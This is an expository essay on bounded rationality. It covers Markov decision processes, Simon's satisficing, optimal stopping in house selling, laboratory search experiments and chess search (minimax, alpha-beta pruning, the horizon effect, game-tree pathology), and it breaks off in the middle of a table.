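# Bounded Agents: Limited Foresight, Few Variables, Finite Time and Memory, and When Good Enough Is the Best Available

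## What optimal control demands, and three reasons an agent cannot meet it

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents choose when their knowledge, time and computing power are limited. An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a program. The American social scientist Herbert Simon coined the term in the 1950s. He wanted to replace economic theory's "economic man", an imaginary chooser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes this chooser as having complete information about the options, perfect foresight of what each would bring, and the ability to solve whatever optimisation problem picks out the best one.

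Optimal control is the branch of mathematics that makes this ideal exact. It is used to find the best way to act, step after step, on a system that a model fully describes. Much of the theory comes from Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) listed uses ranging from planning production lines to scheduling patients at a clinic. The theory is useful even if no real agent could meet its standard, because it lets us measure how far an agent falls short.

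### A problem with two states and two actions

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for each action in each state, and a table of transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

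The textbook section *Decision Processes*, by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, has an example small enough to solve by hand. Each weekend Sam is either healthy or sick, and either parties or relaxes. Partying always brings the larger immediate reward, 10 rather than 7 when Sam is healthy and 2 rather than 0 when Sam is sick. But relaxing makes Sam more likely to be healthy the next weekend. The probability is 0.95 rather than 0.7 if Sam is healthy now, and 0.5 rather than 0.1 if Sam is sick.

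A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Sam has four policies to choose from. Comparing them requires adding up an endless series of rewards, which is usually done with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Here γ is 0.8, so a reward of 10 counts as 8 if it comes next weekend and as 6.4 the weekend after. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to later rewards. The value of a policy from a given state is the expected total of these discounted rewards.

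Bellman's equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. With V(s) for the value of state s under the best policy, it reads:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. Each action has a total, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may come next. The value of the present state is the largest of these totals.

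There is one such equation per state, so Sam has two equations in two unknowns. Suppose the best policy is to party when healthy and relax when sick. Then:

V(healthy) = 10 + 0.8 · [0.7 · V(healthy) + 0.3 · V(sick)]

V(sick) = 0 + 0.8 · [0.5 · V(healthy) + 0.5 · V(sick)]

The equation for V(sick) makes it two thirds of V(healthy). Substituting gives V(healthy) = 10 / 0.28 = 35.71 and V(sick) = 23.81. Relaxing for one weekend while healthy and then returning to the policy would be worth 35.10, and partying once while sick and then returning to it would be worth 22.00. Both are worth less than following the policy throughout, so the guess was right.

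An agent that has these two values needs to look only one step ahead. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, explains that this is enough because correct values already account for everything that comes later. An agent without them has to look further ahead, and the number of steps it considers is its planning horizon. With a horizon of one weekend, Sam compares 10 with 7 when healthy, or 2 with 0 when sick, and parties either way. With a horizon of two, Sam already follows the optimal policy, which is to relax when sick (4.80, against 4.24 for partying) and party when healthy (16.08, against 14.68 for relaxing).

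The loss of a policy is the value of the best policy minus the value of the agent's policy. Solving Bellman's equations for all four of Sam's policies gives the figures below. They count every future weekend, including those Sam didn't consider when choosing. The evaluation horizon, over which results count, can be much longer than the planning horizon.

| Policy | Value if healthy at the start | Value if sick at the start | Loss if healthy at the start | Loss if sick at the start |
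|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party when healthy, relax when sick | 35.71 | 23.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Always relax | 32.81 | 21.88 | 2.90 | 1.93 |
| Relax when healthy, party when sick | 31.88 | 16.25 | 3.84 | 7.56 |
| Always party | 31.54 | 16.15 | 4.18 | 7.66 |

Sam chooses the worst of the four policies when looking one weekend ahead and the best when looking two weekends ahead. If Sam could not tell health from sickness, and so did the same thing every weekend, relaxing would be better than partying.

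### What the method takes for granted

Solving the equations exactly depends on three assumptions that *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes as "rarely true in practice": the states have the Markov property, the agent has an accurate model of how they change, and it has enough computation to finish. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) gave a similar list of ways in which people fall short of omniscience: they do not know all the alternatives, they are unsure about outside events, and they cannot calculate the consequences. The lists differ in part, because an MDP specifies the available actions, while Simon's managers had to find theirs. Together they identify three limits, namely unknown relevant factors, a changing environment, and finite computation.

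Unknown factors are easy to overlook, because nothing in a finished model shows what its builder left out. The Markov property requires the state to include everything about the past that affects the future. If Sam's health also depends on whether a flatmate is ill, and the model leaves the flatmate out, then 0.7 is an average over two different situations, and Sam has correctly solved a model that is slightly wrong.

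Simon met a case of this kind in Milwaukee in the mid-1930s, where the school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together. The two managers seemed to agree on the programme's aims but kept quarrelling over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. The answer in economics books was to shift money until the last dollar did equal good in either use. Simon concluded that the managers could not apply it, because nobody could measure the relation between spending and results. Economists speak of risk when the chooser knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and of uncertainty when the chooser does not. Situations in which nobody can even list the outcomes are harder still.

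Optimal control also requires a model that stays accurate. *Decision Processes* assumes that the model is stationary, meaning that its probabilities and rewards do not change over time. Suppose a flu season cuts a healthy Sam's chance of staying healthy after a party from 0.7 to 0.5. Starting from the healthy state, the old optimal policy is now worth 30.00. Always relaxing is still worth 32.81, because it does not depend on the probability that changed. It is now the optimal policy, so Sam loses 2.81 by keeping the old one. Hansson and Mayer make the general point in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (2013) that unanticipated changes, whether from nature or from an adversary, can make a precomputed solution useless.

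A more radical version of the worry is that the world is too large for the agent to model. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis", which holds that in many problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment and can neither perceive the whole state nor represent the best action for every state. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) supports the hypothesis by arguing that an environment that contains the agent, and runs it as part of its own dynamics, necessarily has more capacity than the agent. Such an agent may lack the capacity to store a fixed optimal solution and should instead keep adjusting an approximate one with new experience.

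The opposing view is the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, that larger models tend to converge on the same representation of the world. If that is right, a suitably trained agent should carry over to the real world without further learning. The containment argument is hard to dispute as a claim about capacity, but it leaves open whether the detail an agent cannot hold affects its rewards. That will vary from problem to problem.

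Even an agent with a complete and permanent model would be limited by finite computation. With ten options at each step, there are ten billion ten-step plans. A computer that checks a million plans a second can check them all in under three hours, but it would need about three million years to check every twenty-step plan.

Bellman's method avoids this count. Bellman wrote that the obvious approach, listing every feasible sequence of decisions and picking the one with the highest return, requires far too much information. An agent that knows what to do in its current state never needs to know its later decisions in advance. *Decision Processes* describes a robot on a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves, which allows about 10⁶⁰ policies. But value iteration, the procedure that extended Sam's horizon from one weekend to two, updates only a hundred numbers for each extra step.

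But the number of states also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables make 2³⁰ states, a little over a billion, and each further variable doubles the number. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, so a table with one byte for each would take up 100 million terabytes. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega et al., 2015) notes that efficient algorithms exist for an MDP that the agent knows, though they are efficient only relative to the number of states. For an MDP that the agent does not know, or whose state it observes only in part, the paper reports no efficient exact method. Such problems are intractable, meaning that they are solvable in principle but only with more computation than any real agent has.

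The classical theory also ignores the time and resources that thinking takes. Optimal control treats the controller as if it computed instantly. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* addresses this gap by defining a program as bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine could run would do better. The statistician Leonard Savage gave an example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To follow the theory strictly, the person would have to compute that digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for this cost, and suspected, but could not show, that the attempt would lead to paradox.

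### A shorter horizon and a smaller alphabet

An agent can simplify its problem by shortening its planning horizon or by shrinking its alphabet, the set of distinct situations or signals it can tell apart. The usual way to shrink an alphabet is state abstraction, in which the agent treats several states as one.

A shorter horizon mainly saves computation. If an agent has ten options at each step, planning three steps ahead instead of ten cuts the number of possible plans from ten billion to a thousand. A shorter horizon also gives some protection against change, because an agent that looks three steps ahead, acts and then looks again never relies on a forecast for longer than three steps. It doesn't make up for variables missing from the agent's model.

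How much reward an agent can lose by planning over a short horizon depends on the discount factor. None of Sam's rewards exceeds 10, so his total discounted reward is at most 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50, and the rewards after the first ten weekends contribute at most 0.8¹⁰ × 50, or about 5.4. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same calculation gives 904 out of a possible 1,000, so a planner with a ten-step horizon may be ignoring most of the reward. These figures are upper bounds, and the actual loss can be far lower. With a horizon of two weekends, the upper bound for Sam is 32, but he loses nothing.

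A smaller alphabet also saves computation. Dropping ten of the thirty yes-or-no variables cuts the number of states from about a billion to about a million. It also eases ignorance of the probabilities, because an agent that learns its model from experience has fewer of them to estimate, and fewer to estimate again after the world changes. But it cannot supply a variable that nobody thought of, and it can create the problem of missing variables where there was none. If Sam lumps health and sickness together, the odds for next weekend depend on what Sam did in earlier weeks and not only on what Sam currently recognises, so the Markov property no longer holds.

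An agent can sometimes make poor choices where they hardly matter. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon plays with exceptional skill, but according to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, it may choose badly in a large fraction of the game's states. Many of those states never occur in games against experts.

### Satisficing

With both simplifications, the agent still looks for the best option, but in a smaller problem. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon questioned the search for the best option itself. His agent sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examines its options one at a time, and takes the first that meets its standard, called the aspiration level. A house seller might accept the first offer above a certain price, and a chess player might look for a good move rather than the best one. Simon named this way of choosing "satisficing" soon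 after the article appeared.

An optimiser looks for the option a with the largest V(a), and has to establish that no other option beats it. A satisficer looks for any a with V(a) ≥ k, where k is the aspiration level, and can stop without knowing anything about the options it has not examined. The satisficer's test also works when options have several merits with no common measure. Someone comparing jobs by salary and climate can require V₁ ≥ k₁ and V₂ ≥ k₂ without deciding how much salary a milder winter is worth.

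There may be no option that meets the threshold k, so Simon let k change. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. If a search keeps failing, k eventually falls to a level that some available option meets.

An economist might reply that this is ordinary optimisation with the time and money spent on search included. The agent should stop when another look would cost more than it is likely to bring, and k is whatever number achieves that. George Stigler published such a theory in 1961. Simon had already worked out the equivalence for the sale of a house, and did not dispute the mathematics. But to find the ideal stopping point, the agent must estimate the marginal cost and return of further search, in a situation that was already too complex for it to optimise. Simon did concede that in the long run an adapting aspiration level might reach the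 optimum, with search costs included. How often it does depends on the circumstances.

Simon used "satisfice" more broadly than the stopping rule suggests. Decision makers can satisfice by finding a satisfactory solution for a realistic world, or by finding the optimum of a simplified one. Simon and three colleagues took the second approach for factories that had to set production levels without knowing future demand. They approximated the cost curves with quadratic functions, so that the best decision follows from a simple linear formula that uses expected sales but not the spread around them. That decision is optimal in the model, and good in the factory if the approximation is decent. Simon thought neither approach was better in general.

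A distinction from Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) underlies all this. Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals under the given conditions, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. In the problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional limits, prices and the composition of foods determine the substantively rational answer, whoever is looking for it. Procedural rationality concerns the method of looking. Simon saw no point in prescribing the right answer to an agent that has no procedure for reaching it with acceptable effort.

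This leaves open how good a satisficing solution is. It can at best match the optimum of the full problem, since loss is never negative. But an agent can choose only among the policies it can find with the information and time it has, and a satisficing rule may well be the best of those. It could even beat a serious attempt at the optimum, as Sam's blunt policy beat the computed one once the flu arrived. With more effort the agent might find something better, or the satisficing solution might already be the best it can get. Which of these is true probably depends on which limit binds and how tightly, and the way to find out is to work through cases where someone has done the calculations.

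## Selling a house when offers come one at a time

In Simon's 1955 example of satisficing, a house owner regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, anything above it as satisfactory, and anything below it as unsatisfactory. Simon expected the objection that $16,000 and $25,000 both count as satisfactory on this scale, yet any sensible owner would prefer $25,000.

Simon replied that the owner may never get to choose between the two, because buyers often turn up one at a time and the owner has to answer each before the next appears. The owner then has to choose between $16,000 now and the chance of something better later, and uses an acceptance price to decide. If several offers arrive together, the owner takes the highest. Simon also pointed out that extra money may matter less as the price rises, in which case a scale with only two values roughly fits the owner's preferences. This second point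 depends on the owner's tastes, but the argument about timing holds even if the owner cares about every dollar.

In a 1953 draft, Simon left the source of the $15,000 figure for a later paper, but he explains it in the appendix to the published article. The owner sets an acceptance price each day to maximize the expected sale price. The best acceptance price for today equals the price the owner can expect if the house doesn't sell today and all later acceptance prices are optimal. Accepting an offer is better than waiting only if the offer is above that figure.

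Simon's owner can calculate these prices by working backwards from a final day, when any offer is acceptable. Suppose one offer comes each day and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, where 1 is the most that anyone would pay. The final day brings 0.5 on average, so on the day before, the owner should accept anything above 0.5. That policy brings 0.625 on average, so that is the acceptance price one day earlier. Going back two more days, the price rises to 0.695 and then 0.742. Mathematicians call this the Cayley-Moser problem. *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers* (2025) studies a version in which offers arrive at random moments, and its threshold also depends on the time left.

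### A threshold that stays put

In the version without a deadline, each offer costs the seller a fixed amount c, which covers advertising, interest and the seller's time. The offers are independent draws from a distribution that the seller knows. *Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter on stopping problems, derives the best policy from the fact that a seller who refuses an offer faces the same problem as at the start, because the offer is gone and its cost has already been paid.

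Let a be the expected net result of following the best policy from that point on. The seller should accept an offer x if x ≥ a. Since the seller's position never changes, a never changes either. To get the next offer X, the seller pays c, and then has either the offer or the prospect of continuing, whichever is worth more. So:

a = E[max(X, a)] − c

Here E stands for the average over all possible offers. Subtracting a from both sides and rearranging gives:

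c = E[max(X − a, 0)]

The right-hand side is the expected amount by which an offer exceeds a, counting zero for offers below a. At the best threshold, this amount equals the cost of one more offer. It shrinks as a rises, so only one threshold satisfies the equation.

If offers are uniform between 0 and 1, an offer exceeds a with probability 1 − a, and those that do exceed it by (1 − a)/2 on average. The equation becomes c = (1 − a)²/2, so a = 1 − √(2c). If c is 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. One offer in five is good enough, so the seller waits for five offers on average and pays 0.10 for them. The accepted offer averages 0.90, which leaves the seller 0.80 after that cost.

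A seller who uses some other threshold a nets (1 + a)/2 − c/(1 − a) on average. Some values for c = 0.02 are:

| Threshold | Average number of offers | Average sale price | Net result | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (take the first offer) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 0.65 | 2.9 | 0.825 | 0.768 | 0.032 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
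| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 | 0.225 |

Setting the threshold too high loses more money than setting it too low by the same amount. A threshold of 0.95 loses seven times as much as one of 0.65, though both are 0.15 away from the best threshold, 0.8. Raising the threshold above 0.8 can add at most 0.1 to the average sale price, while the expected wait grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1. At 0.99, the seller needs a hundred offers on average, and waiting for them costs twice the highest possible offer.

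A more thorough seller might collect a fixed number of offers and take the best. With n offers, this nets n/(n + 1) − 0.02n on average, even if every buyer agrees to wait. The average is highest with six offers, at 0.737. The threshold seller gets 0.80 by stopping as soon as a good offer arrives and continuing to search after poor ones. The textbook chapter also shows that being able to return to earlier offers would not help the threshold seller, who never has a reason to accept an offer already rejected as too low.

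The calculation also covers only the next step. Rosenfeld and Kraus, in *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, explain why this is enough for a shopper who visits stores in search of a low price and can go back to any of them. If the next visit isn't worth its cost now, no later visit will be, because the shopper's best price can only stay the same or fall, and a lower price is harder to beat. The shopper therefore loses nothing by planning only one visit ahead.

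So in this problem, the satisficing rule is the optimal policy, and its loss is zero.

### What the seller has to know

The seller only has to compare two numbers to use the threshold. But Simon observed that setting it requires virtually complete information about the distribution of offers in all later periods. In the version with costs, the seller also has to know c.

Misjudging c loses the seller fairly little. If offers cost 0.02 each but the seller believes they cost 0.08, the seller uses a threshold of 0.6 and nets 0.75, a loss of 0.05. If offers cost 0.08 but the seller believes they cost 0.02, the seller holds out for 0.8 and nets 0.50, when 0.60 was possible.

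Misjudging the distribution of offers can be far worse. Suppose the market weakens and offers now range from 0 to 0.8. The best threshold falls to 0.62, but a seller who still insists on more than 0.8 will never sell and will pay for offers indefinitely. A seller with a threshold of 0.5, which was too low for the original market, would net 0.597 in the weaker one, only 0.024 below the optimum.

When a seller is unsure of the distribution of offers, each offer is also evidence about the market, and a threshold may no longer be the right kind of rule. For example, the market might be either weak, with every offer at 0.5, or strong, with offers of 0.6 and 1 equally likely. Each offer costs 0.02. If the first offer is 0.5, the market is weak and the seller should accept. If the first offer is 0.6, the market is strong and the seller should refuse, since the next offer has an even chance of being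 1. No threshold chosen in advance can accept 0.5 and reject 0.6. *Optimal Strategies for Selling an Asset* investigates when the familiar results still hold for a seller who starts out not knowing the distribution and learns from each offer.

A fixed threshold is also harder to justify when the market changes, because a seller who refuses an offer is no longer in the same position as before. *An Asset Selling Problem with Recall* (Shinkai, 1987) models an economy that moves at random between several states, where the cost of holding the asset depends on the state and the date. A seller in this economy needs a model of how it changes as well as a distribution of offers.

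In *Satisficing*, Radner questioned whether the theory of optimal search is about bounded rationality. By Radner's account, the theory began with a few theorems in which the best policy happened to be an aspiration level. But in fairly simple and plausible variations, the best policy is not an aspiration level, even one that can depend on all past offers. People also set themselves standards in complicated problems where nobody has worked out the optimum. Radner wanted theorists to start from that behaviour and study its consequences, instead of solving ever harder search problems and assuming that people act on the solutions. Optimising the method of search only raises the further question of how to choose that method.

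The objection seems right about explanation. The seller with a threshold of 0.8 knows the distribution of offers and the cost, and has solved the equation, so nothing about this seller's rationality is bounded. The result shows that a satisficing rule can be optimal, but not that a seller with ordinary knowledge would find the right threshold.

In one of Radner's models, a manager looks after several activities, each of which tends to improve while the manager works on it and to decline otherwise. The manager attends to whichever is doing worst, which Radner called "putting out fires". If some way of dividing the manager's attention gives all the activities a chance of staying above zero forever, putting out fires does too, though other policies might give a better chance.

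### Adjusting the standard

Simon described how a seller who doesn't know the distribution of offers might proceed. The seller limits the planning horizon by picking a price at which the house will certainly sell by some later date, and starts with a rather high acceptance price. The seller then watches the offers and gradually raises or lowers the acceptance price until an offer meets it, without using probabilities. Simon called this "a more bumbling kind of rationality" and thought people found it good enough in many practical situations.

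A small calculation suggests why. Suppose a seller first asks for 0.95 and lowers the acceptance price by 0.05 after every refusal, and each offer costs 0.02. In the original market, where offers range from 0 to 1, this seller nets 0.762 on average, 0.038 less than the optimum. In the weaker market, where offers range from 0 to 0.8, the same rule nets 0.508, well below the possible 0.621, but a seller with a fixed standard of 0.8 never sells. Lowering the standard therefore loses a little when the fixed standard is right, but limits the loss when the seller has misjudged the market.

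Under this rule, the seller's minimum price only falls, but Simon's aspiration level can also rise. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) gives the example of a seller who raises the minimum after receiving many offers just short of it. This makes sense if the seller doesn't know the distribution of offers, because a run of high or low offers is then information about what buyers will pay. If the seller knew the distribution, the run would be luck and no reason to change the minimum.

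The seller could also keep the same standard and look for more buyers, perhaps by advertising in another city. Simon considered an agent persistent if it responds to failure mainly by widening its set of options.

Sellers often want more than a good price, such as a quick sale or a buyer who will let them stay until the summer. The German economist Reinhard Selten developed aspiration adaptation theory, first published with Sauermann in 1962, for agents whose goals can't be measured on a common scale. As Rosenfeld and Kraus summarise it, the agent ranks its goals by urgency and sets an aspiration level for each. It tries to raise the level of the most urgent goal first, then the others in order. If it can't meet all the levels together, it lowers one of them, a step called retreat. A seller might give up staying until the summer before accepting a lower price.

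The theory describes a procedure and doesn't guarantee how close the result will be to an optimum. Selten considered it a starting point that would need extensive experiments. *Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation* (Selten, 2008) reports one such experiment, in which people ran a simulated monopoly for fifty periods with a planning tool that showed whether their aspirations were feasible.

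### Search in the laboratory

*Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) tested whether people stop at the first option that is good enough. Students at New York University chose from 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written out in words as a chain of three or seven additions and subtractions, so finding an option's value took effort. In the basic version, 22 students made 657 choices without a time limit. They missed the best option 38% of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 per round, or 17% of the maximum. With 40 options of seven operations each, they missed it 65% of the time and gave up an average of $7.12.

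Checking every sum is tedious, so a student who misses the best option hasn't necessarily made a mistake. To see how students searched, the researchers ran a second version with 76 students, in which the computer paid out whichever option a student had selected at a random, undisclosed moment. This gave students a reason to keep the best option they had found selected at all times. For 68 of them, the selections were consistent with checking options one at a time and switching when they found a better one. The researchers then estimated a threshold for each type of problem, above which students would stop searching. Students' decisions to stop or continue matched these thresholds in about 86% of cases with short sums and 78% with long ones. A fixed time limit fitted the data much less well, because students who found a high amount early tended to stop early.

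This is good evidence for satisficing, but the thresholds were not quite optimal. In the researchers' model of optimal search, the threshold depends on the effort of checking an option, not on the number of options. The students' threshold for short sums rose from about $9.50 with 10 options to about $15.50 with 40. Their thresholds should also have fallen during a round, because the payment moment was random and later discoveries were less likely to count. Caplin and colleagues found no sign of this and suggested that the students were using a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings.

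In an experiment closer to the house sale, the standards did fall, although they should have stayed constant. Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2009), in *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market*, had 38 students search for a wage, with offers arriving at random intervals and a small charge for every second. Each student completed 15 searches, five in each of three environments. When an offer arrived, the student had to name the lowest amount they would accept before seeing the offer, so naming their true minimum was the best strategy. The students had studied the distribution of offers beforehand, and it did not change during a search.

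The first amounts the students named, in their first search, averaged 102% of the optimum. Over the whole experiment, however, the average was 9.90 experimental dollars, against an optimum of 13.42. In searches that lasted at least two offers, students lowered their standards by an average of 4.16 between the first offer and the one they accepted. Learning is unlikely to explain this drop, because their standards recovered almost completely at the start of the next search in the same environment.

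Brown and colleagues then tested waiting and paying separately, in two further groups of 38 students each. When students waited but paid nothing, their standards fell about as steeply as before. When they paid but didn't wait, the fall was much gentler. This suggests that waiting became more unpleasant the longer it went on. If so, some of the apparent loss may not be a loss to the students, since the optimum of 13.42 counts only money. Similarly, Schunk and Winter (2005) note in *The Relationship Between Risk Attitudes and Heuristics in Search Tasks* that behaviour which looks like a simple heuristic might be optimal for someone who dislikes risk.

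Rosenfeld and Kraus asked computer science students to write programs that would shop for a television for them, so that boredom could not affect the search. Prices in the stores averaged 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, and each visit cost 15. The best policy is to buy as soon as a price is 789 or less, which gives an average total cost of about 789. The researchers asked 14 students to write the best program they could and 27 to imitate their own way of shopping. Total costs averaged 828 for the first group's programs and 835 for the second's, a difference that was not statistically significant. The best program in each group came within two units of the optimum.

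About 30 of the 41 programs combined a target price with a limit on the number of stores. If no store met the target before the limit, the program returned to the cheapest store it had visited. Rosenfeld and Kraus interpret this as a form of retreat. The limit serves no purpose when the price distribution is known, because the number of stores already visited doesn't affect whether another visit is worthwhile. Still, the average program spent only about 5% more than the optimum. In a harder task, 57 other students wrote programs to set both price and quality for a monopoly whose profit formula was partly unknown, and their average profit was more than 30% below the optimum.

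## Choosing a chess move by looking a few moves ahead

A chess player has a complete and accurate model of the game, unlike a house seller, who can misjudge the market. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly from there. With unlimited computing power, a player could find the result by working backwards from the end of the game. Since computation is the only limit, chess shows how much a short planning horizon alone worsens play.

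### Minimax

A traditional chess program looks ahead a certain number of half-moves, a half-move being one move by one player. It then applies an evaluation function, a quick formula that estimates how good a position is, to each position where it stops. A simple one counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3 and a queen as 9, and subtracts Black's total from White's. The program works backwards from these estimates, assuming that White always picks the highest value and Black the lowest. This procedure is called minimax. With e(s) for the evaluation of position s, and s′ for a position one half-move later, the value of s at search depth d is:

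V(s, 0) = e(s)

V(s, d) = max over s′ of V(s′, d − 1), if White is to move

V(s, d) = min over s′ of V(s′, d − 1), if Black is to move

Suppose White is one pawn ahead and has three possible moves, each of which allows Black three replies:

| White's move | Value at once | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop a knight | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
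| Take a pawn with the queen | 2 | 2 | −7 | 2 | −7 |
| Push a pawn | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

A program that looks one half-move ahead takes the pawn. If it looks two half-moves ahead, it finds that Black can then capture the queen, so it develops the knight instead.

Minimax resembles Bellman's method, but it deals with an opponent instead of chance and uses estimated values instead of correct ones. If the estimates were correct, looking one half-move ahead would be enough to choose the best move. Simon discussed the problem of valuing positions in 1955, using an imaginary chess game in which the players are paid every ten moves for the pieces they have left. A player with a limited planning horizon would have to consider the value of the position at the horizon as well as the payments, but working out that value exactly would require planning beyond the horizon.

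### What each extra half-move costs

A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves on average (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*), so looking one half-move further ahead multiplies the work by about 30. *Research Re* (2024), a thesis on game-tree search, notes that this exponential growth would limit game programs to shallow searches if they had to examine the whole tree.

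Chess programs can avoid evaluating every position by using a method called alpha-beta pruning. In the example above, the program first works out that developing the knight is worth 0. It then finds that the second reply to the queen's capture leads to −7. The capture is therefore worth at most −7, which is already worse than 0, so the program skips the third reply. The first reply to the pawn push gives −2, which rules out that move as well. The program evaluates six positions instead of nine and chooses the same move.

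If it had looked at Black's strongest reply to the capture first, it would have needed only five. In general, with b moves per position and an even depth d, the smallest possible number is 2 · b^(d/2) − 1. For b = 30, this gives:

| Half-moves | Positions without pruning | Positions with perfect pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 59 |
| 4 | 810,000 | 1,799 |
| 6 | 729 million | 53,999 |
| 8 | 656 billion | 1.62 million |

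At a million positions a second, a program takes more than a week to search eight half-moves ahead without pruning, and less than two seconds with perfect alpha-beta pruning. For perfect pruning, the program has to examine the best moves first, so it must guess well which moves those are. If it examines moves in the worst order, alpha-beta saves nothing.

### Looking for a good move

Simon estimated that sixteen half-moves from the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. Even perfect pruning would leave about two trillion positions to evaluate. When Simon tried a different method on two middle-game positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 variations in each.

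In Simon's method, White looks for positions that are clearly won and picks a move that leads to one of them if Black replies in a certain way. White then checks Black's other replies, plays the move if they all lead to clearly won positions, and otherwise tries another. The method examines fewer positions mainly because White needs only one good continuation after each reply and can ignore the alternatives.

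This is satisficing, because White looks for a good move and stops after finding one. Simon observed that a player who finds a forced checkmate generally plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate. The player loses nothing by stopping there, since a chess game has only three results and no move can do better than a certain win. The house seller in Simon's other example, by contrast, might have received a higher offer by waiting.

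The guarantee holds only if White has checked every relevant reply and judged the final positions correctly. The method also depends on clearly won positions being common enough among all won positions for the player to find some. In the opening, clearly won positions are usually out of reach, and Simon accepted that a general evaluation function might suit that stage better. His figure of 100 variations is a rough estimate based on two positions, but it is so far below 10²⁴ that the exact number hardly matters.

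A minimax program satisfices in Simon's other sense, by finding the best solution to a simplified problem. The simplified problem is a game that ends after a few half-moves, with the evaluation function as the score, and the program plays this game perfectly.

### The horizon effect

The shortened game can reward moves that are bad in the real one. Suppose Black is attacking a white bishop that has no escape. White can also give check with two pawns, and Black's best answer to each check is to capture the pawn. Black must answer a check at once, so each check delays the loss of the bishop.

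A program that searches two half-moves ahead compares a quiet move, which loses the bishop (−3), with a check, which loses only a pawn (−1), so it gives check. On its next turn it makes the same comparison and gives up a second pawn. It then loses the bishop anyway and is down 5 instead of 3. A program that searches four half-moves ahead still gives up the first pawn, because two checks in a row delay the loss of the bishop past the end of its search. On its next turn, the search shows that the second check won't save the bishop, so the program keeps the second pawn and ends up down 4. Only a search of six half-moves shows from the start that the checks won't save the bishop.

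Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, named this the horizon effect in the 1970s. The program makes its position worse to move a danger beyond its planning horizon, which is different from failing to see the danger.

A related error occurs when a search stops halfway through an exchange of pieces, as when the one-move search in the first example counted the captured pawn but not the loss of the queen. The usual remedy is quiescence search, in which the program continues past its normal depth with captures and other forcing moves until the position is quiet, and only then applies the evaluation function. This easily corrects the error in the queen example. For the trapped bishop, the test for quietness must also detect a threat that Black has not yet carried out. A stricter test catches more such cases but lengthens the search.

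### When deeper search makes the choice worse

Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that, in an infinite class of games, searching deeper makes the choice of move more and more random unless the search reaches the end of the game. Researchers call this game-tree pathology. Programmers had good practical reasons to believe that deeper search leads to better moves.

In Nau's games, a player whose choice matters always has m right moves and n wrong ones, so a random choice is right with probability m/(m + n). Nau proved that as the search gets deeper, minimax's probability of choosing a right move approaches this value. The result holds for almost every evaluation function and for all but finitely many combinations of m and n.

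In the simplest case, a program chooses between one right move and one wrong one. Suppose its evaluation function labels each position a win or a loss, and each label has an independent 90% chance of being correct. A minimax search of one half-move then finds the right move 90% of the time. The rate falls to 86% for two half-moves, 77% for four, 67% for six and 53% for ten. A player has a forced win only if every reply by the opponent fails, so one wrong label can hide it, and a deeper search relies on more labels. In deep enough searches, both moves nearly always get the same minimax value, and the program has to pick one at random.

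The proof assumes a very regular tree, with errors that are independent of each other and equally common at every depth. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found that deeper search still made choices worse in a game where the evaluation function becomes more accurate towards the end. Judea Pearl had invented the game for another purpose. Players take turns cutting a grid of random 0s and 1s in half and throwing one half away, and the last remaining square decides the winner. The evaluation function counts the remaining 1s. With a search of one half-move, it finds the right move 59% of the time when fifteen moves remain and 95% of the time when three remain.

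Nau then changed how the board was filled. In the new version, which he called an incremental game, every branch of the game tree carries a random +1 or −1, and the sum along the path to a square determines whether it holds a one or a zero. Positions that share most of their history therefore tend to have similar values. The moves and the evaluation function stayed the same. With fourteen moves left, the chance of choosing correctly was:

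| Half-moves searched | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
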